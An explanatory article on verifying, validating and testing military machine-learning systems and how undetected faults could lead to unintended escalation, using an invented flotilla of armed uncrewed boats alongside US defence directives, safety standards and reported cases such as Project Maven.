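# Verification and validation of military AI, and the risk of unintended escalation

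## Verification, validation and the path from a fault to escalation

Engineers and armed forces use verification and validation to decide whether a system is fit for use. Verification means checking that the system meets its written specification. Validation means checking that it does what its users need under real conditions. A weapon can pass verification and still fail validation. For example, its sensor may work in clear weather, as the specification requires, but not in the fog where the navy that bought it sails.

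Armed forces have long experience verifying and validating guns, aircraft and missiles. They have much less with machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which developers train a model on many examples instead of writing out a procedure. These systems now pick out targets, advise commanders and steer drones. An undetected fault may lead to an unintended engagement, a use of force against people or objects that commanders and operators did not intend to attack. Between two armed states, it may also lead to unintended escalation, a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that neither state's leaders chose.

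### Two checks and two stages of testing

Official definitions follow the same division. In the glossary of the United States Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), verification compares a model or simulation with its developer's description and specifications, while validation compares it with the real world for a specific intended use. The glossary also applies both terms to training data. Verification establishes that the data are good enough to train a credible model, and validation establishes that they suit the mission and the environment. Machine-learning engineers use "validation data" in a different sense, for examples they set aside to tune a model during development. Under the Department of Defense's *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational tests of AI-enabled systems, these examples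 come from the same population as the training data, so a good score on them is not validation in the military sense.

Testing supplies the evidence for both checks, in two stages. Developmental testing takes place during design. Engineers and government test teams measure components, prototypes and then the whole system, looking for limits and defects while there is still time to change the design. Operational testing puts the system in the field with typical military users, under realistic combat conditions, to determine whether it is effective and suitable in combat. Engineers developing a howitzer, for instance, fire it on an instrumented range at a series of elevations and charges and record where the shells land. In the operational test, an ordinary gun crew on exercise, short of sleep and in bad weather, tries to hit targets that a distant observer describes over a poor radio link.

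Good results at the first stage do not guarantee good results at the second. CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, cautions that technical measures of a module or system may not correlate directly with operational performance. In an invented example, a navy keeps a flotilla of uncrewed boats in a disputed strait to intercept hostile drones. Each boat carries a camera, a radar, a gun and a trained model that sorts detected objects into drones, other aircraft, birds and vessels. The model labels 98% of stored images correctly, but at sea it raises so many false alarms over gulls that the watch officer stops reading them.

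### What changes when behaviour comes from data

A howitzer's fire-control computer follows ballistics equations written by programmers. A tester can read the equations, calculate where the shell should land, fire, and compare. The gun also has a simple operating envelope, meaning the stated conditions in which it is intended to work and has been tested. The Department of Defense notes in its guidebook that a minimum and maximum range, a required precision and a maximum rate of fire may be enough to define the envelope for an indirect-fire weapon. Inside those limits the gun's behaviour changes smoothly, and physics predicts the exceptions, such as the disturbed flight of a shell near the speed of sound. Testers who have fired the gun at 10 and 12 kilometres therefore have good grounds to predict how it will perform at 11.

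The boats' recognition model has no such rule to read. Its logic comes from patterns in the training data, and a model for images may have hundreds of millions of adjustable numbers, most of which have no plain meaning. With many common techniques, a very small change in the input can produce a sharply different output, a weakness engineers call brittleness. Failures are therefore scattered inside the envelope rather than gathered at its edge, where a tester would look for them, and in most cases no theory predicts where they will occur. Standard statistical test plans interpolate between tested points, so they tend to make a learned system look more predictable than it is. Tests are also harder to repeat, because nobody can reproduce the same glint on the same wave. The Department therefore advises test teams to measure average and worst-case performance separately, and to use adversarial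 search to find the worst case.

This warning is about a tendency, and the size of the pockets of failure in a given weapon must still be measured. The warning does not apply to AI whose rules programmers wrote themselves, which the Department treats as ordinary software, with the usual difficulties of testing.

Opacity is the difficulty of telling from a trained model's internals why it produced an output or what it will do next. An inspector could print every number in the boats' model and still not know whether it responds to the shape of a drone or to the grey sky behind it. Brittleness makes test results less conclusive, and because of opacity, inspecting the model cannot make up for that.

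Developers train most military models by offline learning, using a fixed body of data before use, and then normally freeze them. Freezing keeps the test results relevant because the model in use is the one that was tested. The conditions of use can still change, however. A difference between the data on which a model was trained or tested and the data it meets in use is called distribution shift. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a targeting model that was trained in forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. It also describes a less obvious case, in which developers train a weapon on many landscapes but run field trials only in temperate Europe. With each round of adjustment, the weapon performs better in Europe and worse in the other landscapes, including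 those in its training data.

In-service learning covers any change in a system's learned behaviour after approval, through retraining, updates or stored memory. It can restore performance lost to distribution shift, but after every change, the approving authority's evidence is about an earlier system. Even retraining on identical data may not reproduce that system. The Department of Defense tells testers in its manual to expect that several training runs on the same inputs may yield different models.

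Emergent behaviour is behaviour of a group or complex system that does not show up when its parts are tested separately. Suppose that each of the invented boats keeps its distance from its neighbours and closes on the nearest unknown contact. One boat on trial would do nothing remarkable, but twelve together might spread across a shipping lane and appear to be blockading it. Tight coupling is a link between systems so direct and fast that a fault in one affects the other before anyone can intervene. A boat that passes its radar tracks straight to the fire control of a shore battery is tightly coupled to the battery. The argument that automated forces could unintentionally start a "flash war" assumes that two opponents can be coupled in the same way.

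### The systems concerned

Four kinds of system raise these problems, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues list examples from public information from 2019 to 2024. The first is weapons that select targets. The Russian Lancet, a drone that searches for a target and crashes into it, reportedly can do this and has been widely used in Ukraine. The second is decision-support tools, such as the American Project Maven and the Israeli Lavender. These tools don't fire weapons, so their faults affect the battlefield when a person accepts their output. The third is groups of drones coordinated by software such as Shield AI's Hivemind. The fourth and newest is AI agents in command and control, which are models that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools, memory and sometimes other agents. The closest example in the list is Defense Llama, Scale AI's language model for command, targeting and drafting reports,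 which had reached the demonstration stage.

Autonomy alone does not make a weapon hard to verify. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the late 1980s, flies towards radar emissions without further orders, but it uses simple tracking functions whose behaviour testers can predict.

Official test procedures cover these kinds of system unevenly. The December 2024 manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have labelled. It leaves out generative AI, which includes language models, until procedures mature. It also leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model learns a strategy by trial and reward. The second omission matters because the Department of Defense lists automated defensive weapons and electronic warfare among the uses of reinforcement learning.

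### Accidental and inadvertent escalation

*Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND monograph, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Under this definition, escalation depends partly on perception. During NATO's 1995 air campaign against the Bosnian Serb Army, planners used Tomahawk cruise missiles against an air-defence target because the missiles suited the task. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the first use of cruise missiles as a major escalation. An armed force that deploys a weapon that uses machine learning in a crisis for the first time could give the same impression, even if the weapon works perfectly.

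Much escalation is deliberate, but it can also be unintended, in two ways. Accidental escalation begins with an act that nobody ordered, as when the model on one of the invented boats labels a rescue helicopter as a drone and the boat fires. Inadvertent escalation begins with a deliberate act that crosses a line the actor did not see. The standard case is Korea in 1950. As United Nations forces drove north, the United States did not recognise that advancing further was likely to bring China into the war, and Beijing did not realise that its attempt to signal its intention had failed. Later work from Chinese records suggests that China's line was the 38th parallel, much further south than the Yalu river on the border, where historians had long placed it.

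Accidents and inadvertent escalation also need different remedies. Better testing can reduce accidents, because an accident starts with behaviour that the designers did not want. It does much less against inadvertent escalation, since a flotilla that meets every requirement may still patrol waters that the other side regards as closed. According to *Dangerous Thresholds*, it helps to inform the party about to act, because threats cannot deter people from a choice they do not know they are making.

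AI can blur the line between accidental and inadvertent escalation. If a decision-support tool misidentifies a fishing fleet as a landing force and a commander orders a strike on it, the order is deliberate but based on an error. Validating the tool, including testing how officers treat its advice, therefore bears on inadvertent escalation too. An essay in War on the Rocks also lists another unintended form, catalytic escalation, in which a third party sets two others against each other. One way to attempt this would be to feed false data to a learned system.

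### Five links from a fault to escalation

In *AI and International Security*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Puscas argues that poor robustness in AI systems can quickly lead to malfunctions, which can in turn lead to miscalculation and escalation between states. This sequence has five steps, and people can interrupt it at any of them. The table shows each step in the invented strait.

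| Link | In the invented strait | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| A fault exists | The training images show almost no helicopters against a low sun, and the model labels one as a drone | Broader training data |
| Testing misses it | The trials take place around midday | Trials that search for failures |
| The system acts on it | A boat fires at a rescue helicopter | An officer's consent, or a separate device that blocks the shot |
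| The opponent reads the act as intended | The neighbouring state reports an attack on its rescue crew | A hotline and a prompt admission |
| The opponent responds before anyone corrects the error | A shore battery sinks two boats within a minute | A required pause before any reply |

The chain as a whole is a hypothesis. Its arithmetic shows why the later links deserve as much attention as the tests. Take these figures, all invented: a 50% chance that the fault exists and a 40% chance that testing misses it, which together make 20%. With the fault aboard, each patrol has a 2% chance of a wrong shot. The opponent has a 30% chance of taking the shot as intended and, if so, a 10% chance of hitting back before an explanation arrives, so that one wrong shot leads to escalation with a probability of 3%. If the navy withdraws the boats after the first wrong shot, the risk over 200 patrols is

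0.20 × (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰) × 0.03 ≈ 0.006,

or about 0.6%. If the navy blames the weather and sails on, it rises to about 2.3%. If instead the navy does withdraw the boats, but the opponent has automated its shore battery so that the 10% becomes 50%, the figure is about 2.9%, although nothing about the boats or their tests has changed. The sum also treats each figure as fixed. In a real crisis several of them would probably rise together, because a frightened opponent is both readier to see intent and quicker to shoot.

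Evidence for the complete chain from fault to escalation is thin. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a plausible case in which a weapon on border patrol misclassifies warning shots as an attack and returns fire, but they do not report that this has happened. Johnson (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, presents a fictional war over Taiwan in which an American warship's AI system misclassifies a Chinese reconnaissance swarm as an imminent attack and strikes first. Chinese systems classify the strike as deliberate and recommend a limited nuclear demonstration, which goes ahead before the operators have understood what is happening. Such fiction can show how each step could lead to the next, but not how often it would.

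History gives some reason to doubt the last of them. Lin-Greenberg (2024), in *Wars are not accidents*, points out that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that leaders often hold back. American policymakers did not retaliate when Soviet troops shot down a spy plane during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and no war with Iran followed when an Iranian-backed drone strike killed three American soldiers in January 2024. These are strong cases, since leaders showed restraint even after deaths and, in 2024, a plainly intended attack. But they concern full-scale war, which is only the most extreme form of escalation, and political leaders had time to choose their response, so they provide little evidence about an exchange that ends before leaders hear of it.

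The Forge, an Australian defence publication, reports that Lin-Greenberg's war games and surveys suggest that destroying a drone draws milder retaliation than destroying a crewed aircraft. If so, the invented boats would be more likely to cause escalation by wrongly shooting down a crewed helicopter than by wrongly shooting down another drone.

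## Stating what the system must and must not do

Testers judge a weapon by comparing its behaviour with written requirements, which they can't do if the requirements are vague. No trial could show that the boats had broken the requirement "The boats shall avoid misidentifying crewed aircraft", because it sets no conditions, measure or limit. A testable version for the invented flotilla might apply whenever a crewed helicopter comes within 3 km, by day or night, with visibility of at least 4 km. The system may then ask permission to fire on the helicopter in no more than 1 approach in 1,000. The navy must also decide how sure it wants to be, for example by demanding a test that would pass a system that exceeds this limit at most one time in twenty.

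### A specification for the invented flotilla

The flotilla has twelve boats, software that coordinates them, and one watch officer in a control room ashore. All the figures in its specification are invented.

| Part of the specification | What the navy writes |
|---|---|
| Place | A patrol box of 40 by 15 km, ending 5 km short of the line that the rival state claims |
| Time | Patrols of up to 12 hours; permission to fire lapses after 90 seconds |
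| Conditions | Day and night, waves up to 2 m, visibility of at least 4 km |
| Targets | Uncrewed aircraft with a wingspan below 3 m, within 3 km of a boat |
| Enemy tactics | Up to ten drones at once, decoys, repainted drones, jamming of radio and satellite navigation |
| Permitted actions | Track and report contacts, follow a drone, warn by radio and light, fire at a drone once the officer consents |
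| Prohibited outcome: wrong target | The boats fire on a crewed aircraft, a vessel or a person |
| Prohibited outcome: wrong place or time | The boats fire outside the box or after permission has lapsed |
| Prohibited outcome: apparent attack | The boats make an approach that the rival state would read as an attack |

The first five rows define the operating envelope. The boats must hold fire and call the officer whenever they are outside it. This rule needs its own test because a boat can follow it only if it detects that it is outside the envelope, for example when fog has cut visibility to 3 km.

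Some prohibited outcomes are easier to test for than others. A clock and a position log can show whether a boat fired late or outside the box. To count wrong targets, the test team must know what every object in the trial was. There is no measure yet for whether the boats appear to be attacking, because that depends on how foreign officers would see them.

### What the American directive requires of testing

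The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09. It applies only to weapon systems, so it does not cover decision-support tools that are not part of a weapon. Paragraph 1.2.a first requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Testing, training and doctrine must together provide sufficient confidence that the system meets three requirements.

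One requirement is that the weapon works as anticipated in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt and take realistic and practicable countermeasures. A trial in which the same target drones fly the same course each morning would not show this. The flotilla's testers would need an opposing team that can watch one trial and then repaint its drones or change their approach before the next.

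The weapon must also complete each engagement within limits on time, area and other factors that match its commander's and operator's intentions. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. Jamming may cut a boat's link to the officer, and the policy then allows it only to end the engagement. Testers should therefore cut the link in the middle of an engagement, and let a drone cross the edge of the box while the gun is tracking it. The weapon must also be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

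The testing standards in Section 3 of the directive apply whichever purchasing route a programme takes. Hardware and software must go through rigorous verification and validation, and the whole system must go through realistic developmental and operational testing, including analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour. The Department also requires repeated cyber testing and tests that any AI is robust "according to design requirements". If those requirements don't cover low sun, a model that fails at dawn can still pass. Testers must also confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the autonomy algorithms on new input data, so they need to measure the speed of a repair before the weapon enters service.

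After the initial operational test, the programme must still collect data from the system and test further changes as the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation instructs. These tests check that the changes have not degraded critical safety features. Testers look for new operating states and examine the system's behaviour in each one. If a change alters how the system moves between states, they may have to repeat operational testing of the whole system. The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more tests.

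This approach suits software with distinct states. Suppose the boats have four: patrol, follow, warn and fire. An update that lets a boat go from following to firing without a warning is easy to spot. But retraining the recognition model may change what it classifies as a "drone" or a "helicopter" without changing the states or the paths between them. Testers who looked only for new states would miss that change.

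### From "ensure" to "sufficient confidence"

In the earlier version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the same measures were to "ensure" that weapons behaved as required. Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 text, calls the new phrase, "provide sufficient confidence", a softer requirement in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). However, Section 3 of the 2023 directive still opens with the aim "to ensure" that weapons function as anticipated.

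Other changes tighten some requirements and loosen others. The 2012 version limited engagements in time, and the new version also limits them in area. Scharre concludes that the Department cannot now field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. The earlier text prescribed regression testing, in which engineers rerun old tests after a change to see whether anything has broken. The new text instead calls for the best available methods. A new glossary entry defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives, which rules out the reading that a weapon should reach the lowest possible risk by never engaging.

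The newer wording is more accurate, because no finite number of trials can guarantee what a weapon will do in war. But "sufficient" and "acceptable" mean little without a number, and the Department of Defense directive contains none. It makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Until someone sets a threshold for the flotilla, one programme manager could claim sufficient confidence after 50 trials without a failure, and another could require 5,000.

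### Requirements hidden in the training data

Developers cannot fully specify a learned system in writing. *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022) contrasts machine learning with ordinary software, where a specification defines either the correct output for each input or the rules by which the program must calculate it. In machine learning, developers choose a data set and a training objective, and the specification of the model's behaviour is implicit in those choices. Testers therefore have no explicit text to verify the model against.

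The navy can define a drone as an "uncrewed aircraft with a wingspan below 3 m", but the model learns what counts as a drone from thousands of labelled pictures. If the labellers marked every small aircraft without a visible cockpit as a drone, the model may classify a distant microlight as one too, following a rule that nobody wrote or approved.

The list of labels can also cause errors. The boats' model has no label for a weather balloon, which the boats will eventually encounter at sea. Kroll and Berzins point out that a classifier with a fixed set of categories must fail on an object that belongs to none of them, unless its designers include a "none of the above" answer and give it special support. Even then, it is hard to say how often the model will use that answer correctly. The navy should still require that the model have an "unknown" label and that the boats hold fire on anything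 that receives it.

Designers can also put explicit limits around the learned part, so that any behaviour within the limits is safe. A conventional program could block the gun whenever a boat is outside the patrol box, and testers could verify that program in the usual way. Kroll and Berzins consider such limits useful but warn that they rest on assumptions that are hard to validate. The block on the gun, for instance, works only if the boat's position reading is correct, and the specification lists satellite navigation jamming among the enemy's tactics.

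### Hazards, severity and probability

American programmes analyse dangers under the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. The standard defines a hazard as a condition that could lead to an unplanned event causing death, injury, occupational illness, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. Analysts rate each hazard by severity and probability. Severity runs from negligible to catastrophic, a category that includes any death and any loss of $10 million or more. Probability runs from frequent to improbable, which generally means less than one in a million, with a separate level for hazards that designers have eliminated. A matrix converts each pair of ratings into a high, serious, medium or low risk, which the appropriate authority must accept before people are exposed to it.

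The Department also ranks the remedies. The best is to design the hazard out, followed by changes that reduce its severity or probability, engineered safety devices, warning devices and, last, procedures and training. For the risk of shooting at a helicopter, replacing the gun with a jammer would rank near the top and telling the officer to be careful at the bottom. Programmes should avoid relying on procedures and training alone where the result could be catastrophic or critical, the next most severe category.

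The method works well for a part such as the bearing the gun turns on. Engineers can run hundreds of identical bearings until they wear out and calculate a failure rate. A trained model fails by giving wrong answers to certain inputs, not by wearing out, so its failure rate depends on how often those inputs occur.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the model mistakes a rescue helicopter for a drone once in 10,000 approaches in ordinary light, but once in 50 when the sun is low behind it. If 1% of approaches come in low sun, the overall rate is

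0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.02 ≈ 0.0003,

or about 3 in 10,000. This comfortably meets the requirement of 1 in 1,000. If the rescue service then moves half its flights to dawn and dusk, the rate rises to about 1 in 100, ten times the limit, although the model is exactly the same. Over 200 approaches in a boat's service life, the chance of at least one such mistake goes from about 6% to about 87%. If nothing else stood between the mistake and a shot, an analyst would probably have to move the hazard from "remote" to "occasional" and the risk from serious to high. An enemy who has noticed the weakness could make matters worse by choosing the light. A probability for a learned component therefore means something only alongside a stated mix of conditions, and a limit on the error rate should apply to each important condition separately.

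Engineers faced a version of this problem long before machine learning. LDRA, which sells software-testing tools, quotes the standard's explanation that engineers cannot estimate the reliability of software the way they do for hardware. The standard therefore combines the severity of a hazard with how much control the software has over hardware. Its five categories of control range from autonomous, where nothing else can detect a dangerous action and safely stop it, to no effect on safety. For software with autonomous control over a potentially catastrophic hazard, the standard is most demanding, and engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code and run in-depth safety tests.

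This avoids a made-up probability, but it assumes that close study of the code will reveal what the program does. That assumption fails for an opaque model like the boats', because its code is mostly generic arithmetic.

### Why escalation is seldom listed

The definitions suggest why a safety analyst would rarely list escalation as a hazard. It may cause injury and damage, but it is neither. The severity scale also puts one death and a war between two states in the same top category, "catastrophic." Estimating the probability of escalation would mean predicting a foreign government's decisions, which safety engineers do not normally do.

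The Department can widen the standard, as it did with Change 1 in September 2023. According to Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, Change 1 added a definition of civilian harm and included mitigating that harm among the requirements a programme may have to meet. The change followed a policy decision to protect civilians better, and a similar decision could add escalation. A larger revision was under discussion in October 2024. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a working group had identified 62 gaps in the standard, but a new version, 882F, would follow only if the group recommended it and a higher council approved. A commercial catalogue entry, GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists Change 1 as the most current version.

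### One hazard analysed in two ways

A hostile drone turns for home and passes low over a crewed patrol ship of the rival state. Four boats follow it, as the specification permits. Their sensors and engines work, and the model has labelled the drone correctly. But to the patrol ship's captain, the four armed boats approaching at 25 knots appear to be attacking.

An analyst using MIL-STD-882E would first look for harm, and the approach itself injures nobody. But if the captain opens fire and sinks two boats worth $3 million each, the $6 million loss counts as critical, and if anyone dies, the result counts as catastrophic. The probability depends on the captain's nerves and orders, and the navy has no failure data for those. The analyst could still find this hazard, because the Department of Defense tells programmes to consider interfaces, operators and the intended use, and offers a separate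 task for analysing groups of systems. However, an analyst who starts by looking for broken parts may never find it.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed system-theoretic process analysis, which treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, here including escalation, and diagram who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback the controllers receive. They then ask how each command could be unsafe even if every component does what its designers intended. The table shows this last step for the coordinating software's order to follow a drone.

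| How the order could be unsafe | In the invented strait |
|---|---|
| The software does not give it | No boat follows, and the drone reaches a crewed ship |
| The software gives it | Four boats follow the drone towards the patrol ship |
| The software gives it too late | The boats set off at high speed to catch up, just as the drone nears the patrol ship |
| The order stays in force too long | The boats keep following after the drone has turned for home |

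The last row resembles a danger described in the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007). A weapon without direct human control might strike a target that is no longer hostile, when a person could have noticed the change and held fire.

Analysts next look for reasons the software would give an unsafe order. In this case, it picks the boats nearest to the drone and ignores what lies beyond the drone. The officer might have intervened, but the control-room display shows twelve separate tracks without warning that four of them are converging on a foreign ship. Both are design faults that testing each boat separately would not reveal.

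Leveson's method covers escalation only if someone includes it among the losses. The method does not calculate how likely the encounter is, so it is better at finding hazards than at ranking them. The navy could use it to list the hazards and then rank them using MIL-STD-882E.

A navy can require that no more than one boat in a flotilla come within 3 km of a crewed rival vessel, and that this boat stay below 15 knots. Testers can verify compliance from position logs. Validating the rule is harder, because the navy needs people who know the rival's doctrine and past protests to judge whether 3 km is far enough. American leaders misjudged what would bring China into the Korean War in 1950. A navy could similarly set the distance too short, and a flotilla that obeyed the rule could still provoke the rival.

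## Checking the training data and the trained model

Once the navy has written its requirements, its testers can examine the recognition model before anyone installs it in a boat. The checks require only the data, the trained model and a computer, so they are cheap and easy to repeat. They are worth running before the navy signs a contract. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy report from the American advocacy group ARI, treats brittleness and opacity as design problems that operators can do little about once a system is in the field. It recommends certification to expose these problems before the contract is awarded.

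### Origins, labels and leakage

Testers first check which camera took each image, when, where and in what weather, and who labelled it. Even a large dataset can consist mostly of pictures taken in one harbour in summer. Records of where the images came from also help testers find false examples that an enemy has planted.

Labels need a separate check. Training one algorithm for Project Maven, the American targeting tool, might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's book on the project. People who label thousands of images make mistakes, and even a low error rate in a common category can leave much of a rare one mislabelled. Suppose the boats' test set has 10,000 images labelled "drone" and 200 labelled "helicopter", and 1% of the "drones" are really distant helicopters. Then 100 of the 300 helicopters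 carry the wrong label. On those 100 images, a model that correctly identifies the helicopters would score lower than one that repeats the labellers' mistake.

Two people can label the same sample independently and send their disagreements to an expert. This will not catch a mistake that both of them make, so the testers also need images whose content they know from another source, such as a helicopter's flight log.

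Developers normally hold back part of their data and test the model on it. Leakage occurs when information from those test images reaches the training process, so that the model has partly memorised the answers. This can easily happen by accident with video, because a boat's camera might take 25 frames a second and neighbouring frames are almost identical. If the developers shuffle all the frames and hold back every fifth, nearly every test image has a near-copy in the training set. The flotilla's 98% score might come from such a shuffle and drop to 91% when the developers hold back whole patrols instead.

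Leakage can also build up slowly. If developers train forty versions, test them all on the same images and choose the one with the highest score, part of its advantage is luck. The navy should therefore keep a final test set that the developers never see.

Even a clean test score applies to new data only if that data resembles the training data, as Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr point out in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (2026).

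### Coverage and the Air Force targeting test

The testers can compare the data with the operating envelope. If they divide the flotilla's envelope into four kinds of light, three sea states, three bands of visibility, six types of object and five enemy tactics, there are 1,080 combinations. A set of 20,000 images would provide fewer than 19 for each, even if spread evenly, and in practice many combinations would have none. The testers cannot fill every gap, but they can insist on images of helicopters in low sun, because a mistake there could kill a rescue crew.

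A United States Air Force test shows how a gap in training data can make a model less accurate. The trade publication Defense One reported the test in December 2021 in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, said the experimental program recognised targets well in perfect conditions, when its data came from a sensor searching at a slant for one surface-to-surface missile. When testers gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", Simpson said.

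The 90% in the headline was the program's confidence in its answers, not the Air Force's own estimate of the program's accuracy. Simpson found that confidence more worrying than the low accuracy, and he blamed the choice of training data.

The Air Force released very little else. The article does not name the program or give the number of test images, the program's performance in the easy condition, or the split between missed missiles and false alarms. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so outsiders cannot tell which of these changes mattered. The case is good evidence that such a collapse can happen, but it cannot be used to estimate how often.

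Armed forces also find such gaps hard to fill, because few people can photograph Chinese or Russian missiles from every side, whereas carmakers can film more pedestrians. Developers increasingly fill the gaps with synthetic images generated from real ones. A synthetic image of a helicopter in low sun fills an empty cell in the table, but it helps only if the software reproduces the glare as the boat's camera would record it.

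Published figures for Maven also suggest that accuracy drops sharply under distribution shift. *Point, click, destroy* reports that models succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan but only 30% in the Philippines, where the background was green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The Kyiv Independent, citing Bloomberg, reports that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and 30% in snow. Neither account gives sample sizes or explains how testers counted a success, and the models may have improved since.

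Better public evidence is scarce. Jon Bateman said in his introduction to an interview with Manson for the Carnegie Endowment that the American government will not tell the public whether its military AI systems work, or how. Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that there is no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate. The rise in civilian deaths does not by itself show that the models were at fault, because the number of deaths also depends on how many strikes commanders ordered and where.

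### Calibration of confidence

A model is well calibrated if about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Testers check this by grouping answers by confidence and counting the correct ones in each group. In Simpson's test, confidence exceeded accuracy by 65 percentage points.

Poor calibration matters most when other parts of the system use the confidence figure. Suppose the boats' software prompts the officer to look again whenever confidence is below 80%. A model that is right a quarter of the time would trigger that prompt almost every time if it reported 25% confidence, but never if it reported 90%.

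Developers can correct the confidence figures with fresh labelled data, but the correction holds only for conditions like those in the new data. The model still produces an answer when an input is far from any training example, with nothing to show that the answer is a guess. One remedy is to train a group of models separately, called an ensemble, and treat disagreement among them as a warning. But if they all learned from data with the same gap, they may all make the same mistake. Stadelmann and colleagues add that many existing systems lack such methods, which often need a lot of computing power and expertise, and that a model can still be confidently wrong.

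### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate model can flood the watch officer with false alarms if real threats are rare. Suppose the flotilla's sensors follow 100,000 moving objects, or tracks, and 100 of them are hostile drones. The model detects 95% of the hostile tracks and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Hostile | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
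| Alarms | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are real. A developer could honestly report a far better result for the same model by testing it on 1,000 hostile and 1,000 harmless tracks. It would then raise 950 true alarms and 10 false ones, so 99% of its alarms would be real. Testers should therefore ask for the two error rates separately and apply them to the mix of traffic they expect at sea.

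That mix depends on politics. In open war, with 5,000 hostile tracks among the 100,000, about 83% of alarms would be real. In a tense peace, when a mistaken shot could most easily start a war, more than nine in ten would be false. For even half the peacetime alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 1 in 1,000. Requiring a second sensor to agree could also achieve this. If that sensor had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 90 true alarms and 10 false ones would remain. But a gull that resembles a drone on camera may also resemble one on radar, in which case the second sensor would remove fewer false alarms.

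Testers also need to know how many images go into one decision. Stadelmann and colleagues describe an inspection model that is right on 95% of images but has to examine up to 30 images of a large item. For an item with 30 images, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5%, if the errors are independent.

### A frozen model in a changing war

Stadelmann and colleagues know of no machine-learning system that keeps learning after deployment. Freezing a model before deployment helps testers because they can run the same image twice and expect the same answer. A digital fingerprint of the model file can also confirm that each boat carries the model they approved.

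The drawback of offline learning is that the model cannot learn from anything it encounters after training. Suppose the enemy flies dark grey drones in March and white ones among flocks of gulls in June. A human lookout might learn to tell the white drones from the gulls within a day. The frozen model will be as likely to mistake the hundredth white drone for a gull as the first, unless the navy permits some form of in-service learning.

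Some changes don't show in the images. If local fishermen start using small drones to find shoals of fish, the model can still label each drone correctly, but the boat may be wrong to fire because a drone is now less likely to be hostile.

Kroll and Berzins ask how anyone can know when a data set is out of date, and whether an adversary could cause the resulting loss of performance. Testers can get a partial answer by training a copy of the model on data up to December and testing it on data from each later month. If accuracy falls from 95% in January to 88% in June, the navy knows roughly how fast its data go out of date. But this test measures only past changes, so it can't show how the model would handle a new tactic that an enemy saves for the first day of a war.

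### Learning actions from recordings

The recognition model only labels what the sensors detect. Software that steers the boats must choose actions, and developers may train it by reinforcement learning. A navy can hardly let an untrained program learn by trying actions and receiving rewards with armed boats in a disputed strait. In offline reinforcement learning, the program learns instead from recordings of what crews or older software did. It learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Many methods estimate the value of every available action, which is the total reward expected to follow from it, and choose the action with the highest estimate. But the recordings show results only for the actions that the crews or older software took.

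Suppose a policy has to choose the speed of a boat that is 2 km from a drone. In the recordings, crews approached at 10, 15 and 20 knots and earned average scores of 4, 5.5 and 7. A straight line fitted to these scores predicts 11.5 at the boat's top speed of 35 knots. The true value is −5, because at that speed the hull slams so hard that the camera loses the drone. The policy chooses 35 knots, and the recordings don't show the error because they include no approaches at that speed.

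The error also spreads to earlier decisions. When the drone is still 5 km away, the boat can hold its position, which the recordings value at 8, or follow. Following earns nothing in itself but leads to the choice of speed. The program discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, so it calculates

value of following = 0 + 0.9 × max(4, 5.5, 7, 11.5) = 10.35.

If the calculation used only the recorded speeds, the value would be 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, and the boat would correctly hold its position, as crews did every day. It does the opposite because the calculation includes a guess about a speed that nobody has tried.

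Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this extrapolation error. The estimates can be too low or too high, but a policy that picks the highest one tends to pick an overestimate. If the program could practise, it would try 35 knots, score badly and correct its estimate.

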